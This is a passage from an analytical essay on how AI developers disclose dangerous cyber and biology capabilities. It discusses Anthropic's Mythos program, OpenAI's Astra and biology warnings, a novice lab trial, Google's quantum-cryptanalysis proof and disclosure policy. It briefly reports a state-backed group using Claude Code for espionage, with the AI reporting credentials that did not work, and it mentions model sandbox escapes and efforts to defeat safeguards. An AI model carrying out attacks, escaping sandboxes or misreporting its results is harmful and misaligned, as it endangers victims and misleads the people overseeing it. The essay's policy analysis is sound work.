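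Garrity's employer sells information about which flaws attackers exploit, so it has some interest in persuading customers that finding more flaws is not enough. His figures also leave out most of the partners' work. Mozilla alone reported more repairs in one version of Firefox than he counted in the entire ledger. Glasswing seems to have helped well-staffed companies considerably, while giving many volunteer projects more reports than they could handle.

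### Governments, banks and security teams

Advice for everyone else came quickly. In a guide updated on April 16, the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry group, told security managers to expect a flood of patches, according to IT Brew's *With Project Glasswing, CSA warns IT pros to prepare* (2026). The group predicted that security teams would probably be overwhelmed at first. It also held meetings where security chiefs could compare plans. Its head, Jim Reavis, warned in TechTarget's *First month of Mythos Preview testing exposes 10K flaws* that the patches would alert attackers to the flaws. Glasswing therefore made its partners' software safer but put more pressure on customers who update slowly.

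Banks had reason to pay attention because one of the largest, JPMorganChase, was a launch partner. Anthropic said that Mythos had helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal broke into a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. That benefit came from access to the model. A regional bank that had only read about Mythos could tighten its procedures and update its software sooner, but it could not use Mythos to examine that software.

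In June, Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries, which partly addressed the complaint about who gets protected. They included suppliers of power, water and healthcare, which the first group had mostly lacked. Anthropic still chose the organisations, though it said it had worked closely with the US government beforehand.

In May the Dutch government raised concerns about the model's ability to build complete attacks by itself, according to Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws*. Later the US government issued an export control directive to suspend all access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as Anthropic announced on its website. Anthropic continued the series in November with Mythos 5.2, which it said was better at finding flaws, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting,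 Fewer Sandbox Escapes*.

The American cybersecurity agency CISA also issued a directive that recommends patching the most dangerous flaws within three days. It would be a mistake to credit Anthropic with the directive, because ordinary exploitation was fast enough to justify it. But a three-day target protects an organisation whether or not the attacker uses AI.

### OpenAI's notice about Astra

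When OpenAI said on August 7 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, the public had known about Mythos for four months. Criminals and hospitals that followed the news learned little from the notice except that another company was about to have such a model. The notice therefore probably had less effect on attackers and defenders than Anthropic's announcement of Mythos.

The notice did add a forecast that people could check. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed that the model had crossed the threshold, so the August warning was right, at least by the company's own tests. OpenAI began the rollout two days later, which means the warning came 27 days before anyone outside a small group could use the model.

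If defenders need a year to protect half of the vulnerable systems, they will protect only about 5% in 27 days. Organisations install half of the patches for flaws that attackers are known to use within 43 days, and at that pace the share would be about 35%. But those organisations know which patch to install, whereas the August notice named no flaw. It could have prompted companies to test their backups or more quickly install patches they already had, but there is no public count of how many did.

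The rollout also did not give criminals the capability immediately. OpenAI planned to restrict the most advanced cyber functions at first, so attackers had to defeat the safeguards, steal the model or wait for a comparable one. Defenders therefore had more than 27 days to prepare, though the exact number is unknown. They had 25 of those days because OpenAI issued its warning before it was certain. If later tests had cleared the model, people who say that developers exaggerate would have cited the warning as an example.

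### Whether attackers responded

Attackers had been using AI well before Anthropic announced Mythos. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to try to spy on about 30 organisations that September. By the company's estimate, the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, including looking for weaknesses and writing attack code. People chose the targets and approved the important steps. The group broke into only a few of the organisations, and some of the passwords Claude reported obtaining did not work.

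Outside researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical evidence for anyone to verify the report. If the report is accurate, a capable group had found the idea and put it into practice seven months before the Mythos warning. The warning could still have reached less capable groups, or persuaded capable ones to invest more.

Other evidence from before April suggests the same thing. By Rapid7's count, known exploitation of new, serious flaws had already doubled in 2025. VulnCheck (2026) tracked more than 14,400 pieces of attack code for flaws published in 2025. The number of flaws with such code had risen by 16.5%, largely because people were generating code with AI, though some of that code did not work.

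After the warning, Garrity examined attacks in the first half of 2026. His *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (2026) gives a mixed picture.

| Garrity's measure | Before | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited flaws that attackers used on or before the day of publication | 28.9% (2025) | 23.4% |
| Median time from publication to known exploitation | 120 days (2025) | 80 days |
| Known exploited flaws as a share of all published flaws | 2.7% (second half of 2023) | 1.4% |

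Attackers exploited 10% more flaws than in the previous six months, but the number of published flaws rose by 45%. About 200 flaws came under attack within a month of publication, roughly the same as in earlier years. Exploitation was getting faster overall, but it had not yet increased in proportion to the number of new flaws. Garrity's median is much longer than the five days Rapid7 found because Rapid7 studied serious flaws in CISA's catalogue, while VulnCheck's list is far broader.

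He also looked at 1,061 flaws found with AI's help. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same share as for flaws in general. Of 126 published flaws whose discovery he attributed to Anthropic, attackers had exploited one, in the website software Ghost. He concluded that the evidence so far did not justify the alarm, though he called the risk real and said it was too early to know whether attacks would catch up.

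The half-year totals are a poor measure of the effect of a warning issued on April 7, because 96 of the 181 days came before it. If attackers had exploited 20% more flaws from that day on, the half-year total would have risen by only about 9%. The observed rise of 10% is therefore equally consistent with a noticeable response to the warning and with a trend that was already under way.

Even the pessimistic reading would not show that the warning did net harm. If the warning caused the whole 10% rise and attempted attacks rose in proportion, it would still have been worthwhile as long as it led defenders to reduce the share of unprotected targets by more than about 9%, for example from 60% to 54%. Firefox's users may well have gained that much, though organisations already falling behind on patching may have gained nothing.

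Threat reports from after April describe much the same behaviour as earlier ones. Recorded Future (2026) found that in the first half of 2026, AI mostly strengthened attackers' existing methods rather than replacing them with fully autonomous operations. Koch (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* after reviewing reports by governments and companies. He expects AI to make phishing, password theft and the use of published flaws cheaper, but not to make every petty criminal an expert. Rapid7 made the related point that attackers can exploit a flaw only if the target's settings and design allow it.

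These reports could miss important attacks, such as those by a skilled group that uses AI to find a secret flaw and exploits it against a few victims. The earlier studies of zero-day attacks showed that such attacks can stay out of the statistics for a year or more. Investigators also cannot always tell whether AI helped an attacker. Because no surge was visible by the summer, the warning probably did not set off a rush of crude attacks, but this is weaker evidence against an increase in careful ones.

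### What is missing is a comparison

No one can observe what would have happened after April 2026 without Anthropic's warning. AI-written reports of flaws were already improving, attackers were already getting faster, and OpenAI released a comparable model within weeks. Anyone who simply compared the months before and after the warning would attribute all of these changes to it.

Glasswing also combined a public warning with private access to the model. Mozilla's repairs show what a good security team can do with that access, but not whether the announcement helped anyone without it. Anthropic could have given Mozilla access without telling the public.

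Anthropic's staggered expansion of the project could help separate the effect of the warning from the effect of access. About 50 organisations had access from April and about 150 more gained it in June, so for eight weeks the second group had only the warning. If Anthropic published how many serious flaws each group repaired in those weeks, and how many attacks each suffered, outsiders could estimate what access added. Because the first group included some of the world's richest software companies, an analyst would also have to compare each organisation with its own earlier record.

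That would still not measure the effect of the public warning, because both groups heard it, as did all similar organisations. Researchers could instead look for changes that only a warning would be likely to cause, such as a jump in discussion of AI-assisted hacking on criminal forums in the days after April 7. OpenAI found a small effect of this kind when it monitored forums after announcing GPT-2. A similar study of Mythos would be useful even if it found no effect, because it would show whether attackers were paying attention.

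### OpenAI's warnings about biology

OpenAI's warnings about biology came earlier and have had fewer visible effects. In February 2025 the company wrote that its models were on the cusp of being able to help novices create known biological threats. In June it said it expected future models to reach "High" capability in biology, the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help of that kind. In July it released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could carry out tasks on a computer. As a precaution, OpenAI treated the model as High, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. Anthropic had taken a similar step in May with Claude Opus 4.

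These warnings did not describe how to make biological weapons, and worried officials had been saying for years that technology might make such weapons easier to produce. The warnings created an attention hazard because they told people without scientific training that a product they already used might soon be able to help them. No known attack has resulted, but such attacks are so rare that this proves little.

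The preparation most clearly traceable to the warnings took place inside OpenAI. The High rating required the company to have safeguards in place before release, so it trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, added systems that monitored conversations about biology, and offered rewards to outsiders who could defeat these protections. Unusually, the forecast committed the company to act, so it would have done some good even if no government had read it.

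OpenAI also held a meeting of biodefence researchers and officials in July 2025, and that autumn it helped finance Valthos and Red Queen Bio, two start-ups working on defences against biological threats. These investments directly address the danger in the warning, but they are small compared with the cost of protecting a population. An investor in biodefence also has a financial reason to talk about biological danger, though OpenAI's stake in these firms was tiny compared with its main business.

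The warnings' link to government policy is weaker. The White House's AI plan of July 2025 called for federally funded institutions to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers. Screening is a defence that a general warning can support. But President Trump had already ordered officials to revise the screening rules in May, before OpenAI's June forecast, and biosecurity experts had been asking for stronger rules for years. The warnings may have strengthened the experts' case without prompting the policy.

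### A trial with novices

The warnings rested mainly on written tests and experts' judgement, which can show that a model gives the right answers but not that a beginner could use them in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues tested whether beginners could do so in a randomised trial published in February 2026. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either mid-2025 AI models and the internet, or the internet alone. For eight weeks, the participants attempted the kinds of laboratory tasks that someone would need to master to produce a virus.

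Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the central series of tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI therefore gave no detectable help on the main measure.

Other results were slightly more favourable to AI. The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks. On one of these, 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of the group without AI. The researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have hindered people modestly or helped them a lot.

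The trial was also too small to rule out an important effect on the main measure. With so few successes, a rough calculation gives a 95% range for the difference from about 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better. At the upper end, AI would have nearly doubled the completion rate. An increase that large across thousands of would-be attackers would matter, even if nearly all of them still failed.

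Hong and colleagues' result does count against any claim that the models of mid-2025 could turn a typical beginner into a competent virologist within two months. OpenAI had said only that its models might be close to giving novices meaningful help, and it had described its High rating as a precaution. The result suggests that the precaution came early. An early warning is most useful if the capability arrives later, but it also damages the company's credibility most if the capability does not arrive.

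The trial cannot show which of those will happen. Newer models have since surpassed the ones it tested, and nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with the models of 2026. It also studied beginners, so it did not measure how much AI would help a trained biologist, who would start much closer to success. Repeating it with current models, the same tasks and an internet-only group would give the biology warnings the comparison that the cyber warnings lack, at least on whether the capability exists.

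## Choosing what to say, to whom and when

Each of the AI developers' warnings in 2025 and 2026, such as Anthropic's about Mythos, combined decisions about what to reveal, to whom and when. A developer can make these decisions separately, so it has many options between announcing everything and staying silent.

### Revealing the cost of an attack but not the method

In March 2026, Google's researchers disclosed the strength but not the details of an attack on elliptic-curve cryptography, the encryption behind Bitcoin and Ethereum. They estimated that breaking it would take fewer computing resources than previously thought. A Bitcoin user signs payments with a private key, and the attack works out that key from the matching public key.

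*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) gave figures for two versions of the attack. One needs at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other at most 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. A logical qubit is an error-corrected unit built from hundreds of physical qubits. A Toffoli gate is a resource-intensive basic operation, and the number of them largely determines how long the attack takes.

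Google's estimate of fewer than 500,000 physical qubits applies to both versions. A machine that had done the first half of the calculation in advance could find a private key about nine minutes after receiving the public key. Bitcoin's network takes ten minutes on average to record a payment, so a thief could sometimes redirect the money before then.

Google's team had previously published its circuits, the sequences of operations that carry out such attacks. This time it published only the computing resources they require. Babbush and colleagues argued that people who overestimate these resources will put off replacing their encryption, but that the circuits could help attackers long before everyone had replaced it. Babbush and Neven (2026) wrote in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* that Google was also in contact with the US government about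 how to share the research responsibly, and they urged other research teams to take the same approach.

Publishing the figures without evidence would have caused a different problem. A cryptocurrency keeps its value only while people trust it, so even a false claim about its security can do damage. The researchers therefore published a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a claim is true without revealing the details behind it.

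Most of the attack's computation goes into one step, adding two points on a curve, repeated many times. The researchers wrote a program that runs a circuit for this step on about 9,000 random inputs, checks the answers, and counts the qubits and gates. They ran it inside software that produces a short proof of the program's output without revealing the circuit. The program derives the random inputs from the circuit, so the researchers could not simply pick easy ones.

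A circuit that got 1% of inputs wrong would have almost no chance of passing 9,000 tests. One that got 0.1% wrong would pass about once in 8,300 attempts and would still be accurate enough for the attack, which only needs correct answers on most inputs.

### A forged proof and a short-lived secret

*We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* describes how Trail of Bits, a security company, forged a better result two weeks later. Google's circuits for a single addition used either 1,175 qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates, or 1,425 qubits and 2.1 million Toffoli gates. Trail of Bits produced a proof that it had a circuit with 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates.

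The company had found flaws in Google's checking program but had made no scientific breakthrough. One flaw let a circuit perform a Toffoli gate under an invalid code, so the program carried out the gate without counting it. Another let a circuit erase a qubit in a way that the rules of quantum computing forbid. The program accepted the forged proof, and nobody could have told it from a genuine one.

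Babbush and colleagues released a corrected version on April 15, and Trail of Bits said the flaws did not affect Google's scientific claims. But the episode showed that anyone who relies on such a proof has to trust the program that did the checking. Trail of Bits found the flaws because Google had published that program's code, so others who use this method have good reason to publish theirs.

The circuits themselves stayed secret for only about two months. On June 1, the French researcher André Schrottenloher published *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026), which describes his design in full so that others can reproduce it. The design needs about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and 6.5% to 10% fewer gates. Craig Gidney, who had found Google's improvement, congratulated him the same day. Gidney's *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026) explains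 that Schrottenloher worked out the key ideas from the Google team's earlier papers.

Gidney gave three reasons to expect such secrets to fail. Announcing a secret solution draws many more people to the problem, especially in a field as small as quantum computing. Knowing that a solution exists can also make it much easier to find. Finally, criminals learn from a proof whom to threaten. He concluded, "We should just publish openly."

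His first reason is attention hazard, and there is some evidence for it. He wrote that Google's paper had directly prompted a public challenge to improve such circuits. Long, Pender and colleagues (2026) report in *ECDSA.Fail* on an open contest in which more than 100 people and their AI agents worked on the same step. By July 26, their best circuit's score (qubits multiplied by gates) was more than 50% below Google's. Long and colleagues caution that the comparison is inexact because the rules differed.

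Google's experience suggests that experts can sometimes quickly work out an attack's method once they know how strong the attack is. But they had an unusual advantage in this case, because the key ideas were already in print. The loss of secrecy has harmed nobody so far, because no existing quantum computer can run any of these circuits. If attackers could use a method immediately, even two months of secrecy might be valuable, because makers of self-updating software can protect most of their users in that time.

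### What such a proof could show about AI

A zero-knowledge proof works only for claims that a program can check. An AI developer could use one to show that it has an input that breaks a particular browser version, without revealing the input. According to Babbush and colleagues, earlier researchers had tried this method on already reported software flaws. The method could have helped Anthropic answer sceptics who doubted the unpatched flaws it said it had found.

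But such a proof would not show whether an AI model had found the flaw without human help, how many false alarms it had raised, or how much the search had cost. Outsiders need those facts to judge how dangerous the model is. In principle, a developer could prove that a particular model had passed a test. However, the proof software has to account for every step of the model's calculation, which would take a huge amount of computing for a large model. No program can check whether a new germ would spread between people, or whether a novice could make it.

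For most claims about AI, a test by an outside body such as AISI is more informative, though people then have to trust the testers. A developer can also publish a hash, or digital fingerprint, of its report on each flaw. When it releases the report after the flaw is fixed, anyone can check that the report hasn't changed since the hash was published. Until then, nobody can tell from the hash whether the flaw is real.

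### A channel for private reports

In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) designed a system for telling defenders about dangerous AI capabilities before telling the public. They interviewed 66 experts and adapted the coordinated disclosure process used for software flaws.

The process starts when a finder reports the capability to a coordinator, preferably an office in the US government. The finder may be an independent researcher or may work for the developer, a government or a testing organisation such as METR. The coordinator decides how serious the report is and passes it to the agency responsible for that kind of danger, such as CISA for cyberattacks. That agency checks the evidence and works with other defenders, who may include AI companies, firms that rent out computing power and suppliers of synthetic DNA. O'Brien and colleagues estimated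 that an office with 15 staff could handle 100 to 1,000 reports a year for about $8 million.

In their example, a company discovers partway through training that its model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure without help. The company tells the coordinator, which tells CISA. CISA confirms the finding and alerts the National Security Council, while the company tightens security around the model. Government agencies and the company then use the model to find flaws in several industries so that they can be patched. A year later, a hostile state builds a similar model and achieves very little with it.

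The example optimistically assumes that defenders have a year and that infrastructure owners install the repairs. Open-weight models have recently taken only four to seven months to catch up in cyber capability. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the system works only if attackers do not know about the capability or cannot get a model that has it.

Companies and researchers also have reasons not to report. A company may fear that officials will leak its trade secrets. A researcher who shows that a model can infer classified nuclear information might be breaking the law. In 2024 there was no obvious office to contact. O'Brien and colleagues warned that a researcher with no trusted channel might go public too early and alert attackers. They wanted Congress to strengthen the reporting duties in President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump later revoked.

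### Private notice or public warning

Private notice creates almost no attention hazard unless somebody leaks it. Suppose each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking the notice before the public announcement. The chance of at least one leak is about 10% with 10 recipients, 39% with 50 and 87% with 200. A leak can be worse than a public warning, because attackers may hear of the danger before most defenders do. The developer can limit the damage by telling many organisations that the capability exists but giving the technical details only to those that need them to write a fix.

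Whoever chooses the recipients also decides who gets protected first. A bank that hears three months before its rivals has a commercial advantage, and a developer may be tempted to start with its own customers. Small hospitals and schools are unlikely to be chosen, though they may need the time most. A government coordinator with published criteria could choose more fairly than a company. But a government might want to keep the capability for its own attacks, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it reassure other countries that it won't do this.

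A private notice also puts less pressure on organisations to act than a public warning does. Software makers patched faster when flaws were public, and Fiat Chrysler recalled its vehicles only after the Jeep demonstration made the news. A developer can add some of that pressure by setting the date of the public announcement when it sends the private notice. O'Brien and colleagues listed the lack of deadlines for reporting dangerous capabilities as a weakness of existing arrangements.

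Private notice works best when a few organisations can protect everyone else, as browser makers can. Swire's argument for disclosure applies when thousands of organisations each have to protect themselves, because nobody can reach them all privately.

### Forecast, demonstration or release

A developer can warn when it expects a capability, when it first sees the capability in a test, or when it releases the model. Suppose it can forecast the capability six months before that test and releases the model two months after the test. An open-weight model with the same capability follows five months after the release. The table assumes that defenders need a year to protect half of the vulnerable targets, and it uses invented figures for the chance that each warning is right.

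| When the developer warns | Time before the open-weight model | Share protected by then | Chance that the warning is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 13 months | 53% | 50% |
| First demonstration | 7 months | 33% | 95% |
| Release | 5 months | 25% | 99% |

If the forecast is right, it protects twice as many targets as a warning at release, but half the time it is wrong and defenders will have prepared for something that does not happen. How much that matters depends on the preparation. A hospital that tests its backups or installs overdue updates benefits even if the forecast is wrong, so it can reasonably start as soon as the forecast is made. It may prefer to wait for a demonstration before replacing expensive equipment that is vulnerable only to the predicted attack.

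For software that updates itself, there is much less reason to warn early. If its maker can protect half of the remaining unprotected users each month, it can protect 97% of all users in five months.

A forecast is more useful if it includes a probability and a date, so that each organisation can decide what is worth doing. Gidney, for example, thought there was between a 10% and 50% chance that a quantum computer able to break current encryption would exist within years. He thought this was high enough for security professionals to take seriously.

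A first demonstration gives outsiders evidence they can check while the developer still controls the model. Thieves can also learn from it that the model is worth stealing, so the developer should secure the model before announcing the capability. If the developer waits until release to announce it, society loses time it could have used to prepare while only the developer had the capability.

### What the law requires

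Developers can still wait to tell the public about a model's dangers, because the law generally requires them to do so only when they release the model. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text of California's law, which took effect on January 1, 2026, and covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Before or when they release such a model, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and say how far outside testers were involved.

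The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model commits without meaningful human supervision, or a loss of control over the model. The definition excludes information available in a similar form elsewhere. This exclusion resembles Shevlane and Dafoe's idea of counterfactual possession.

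Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without undermining that protection, and keep the unredacted version for five years. A company can therefore publish how strong a capability is while withholding the method.

A large developer does not have to publish a report on a model it uses only internally. It sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its risk assessments, normally every three months, and these summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) adds that developers have 15 days to report a serious safety incident, or less if lives are in immediate danger.

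The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which on its face covers exaggeration as well as false reassurance. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a developer doesn't break the law if such a forecast turns out to be wrong.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, follows California's law closely but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to send the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each model that poses systemic risks. They publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce those risks, and they may leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or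 reveal sensitive commercial information.

These rules give regulators more information than the public, but California's law does not require a developer to contact the organisations most at risk. If a model can break into a piece of software, the software's maintainer may have to learn this from the developer's website.

### One capability, with and without a remedy

Suppose a developer finds that its unreleased model can break into the remote-control software used by 1,000 water utilities. Three companies make the software, and the developer expects an open-weight model to have the same ability in six months.

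The developer first gives the three software makers the details of the flaws, tells CISA, and schedules a public announcement for 45 days later, or sooner if the news leaks or an attack begins. In the announcement, the developer will disclose that the model can break into such systems and how often it succeeded, but not the method. An outside tester will confirm the result.

In those 45 days, the makers automatically update the software at 600 utilities. The other 400 have to install the update themselves. If the public warning persuades 100 of them to do this in time, the number of unprotected utilities falls from 400 to 300. By the break-even rule, attempted attacks could then rise by a third before the warning did more harm than good.

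Now suppose that the weakness is in the pumps' electronic controllers, which cannot receive updates and would take ten years to replace. Naming the controllers in public might persuade only ten of the 1,000 utilities to disconnect theirs in time. That would leave 990 unprotected, so the announcement would be harmful if it increased attempts by little more than 1%.

In that case, the developer should tell the controllers' makers and CISA privately rather than name the controllers in public. The makers can change the next design, and CISA can help the utilities that serve the most people guard or disconnect their controllers. The developer also has a much stronger reason to delay releasing the model. It can still publicly advise all water utilities to practise running their pumps by hand and to store more water. These measures would help against many kinds of attack, and recommending them would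 not direct attackers to the controllers.

A 45-day deadline would make little sense when nobody can write a patch. The developer can instead decide in advance to publish if somebody finds a remedy, another company reveals the weakness, or evidence emerges that attackers already know about it. Once attackers know, a warning is worthwhile even if only ten utilities can act on it.
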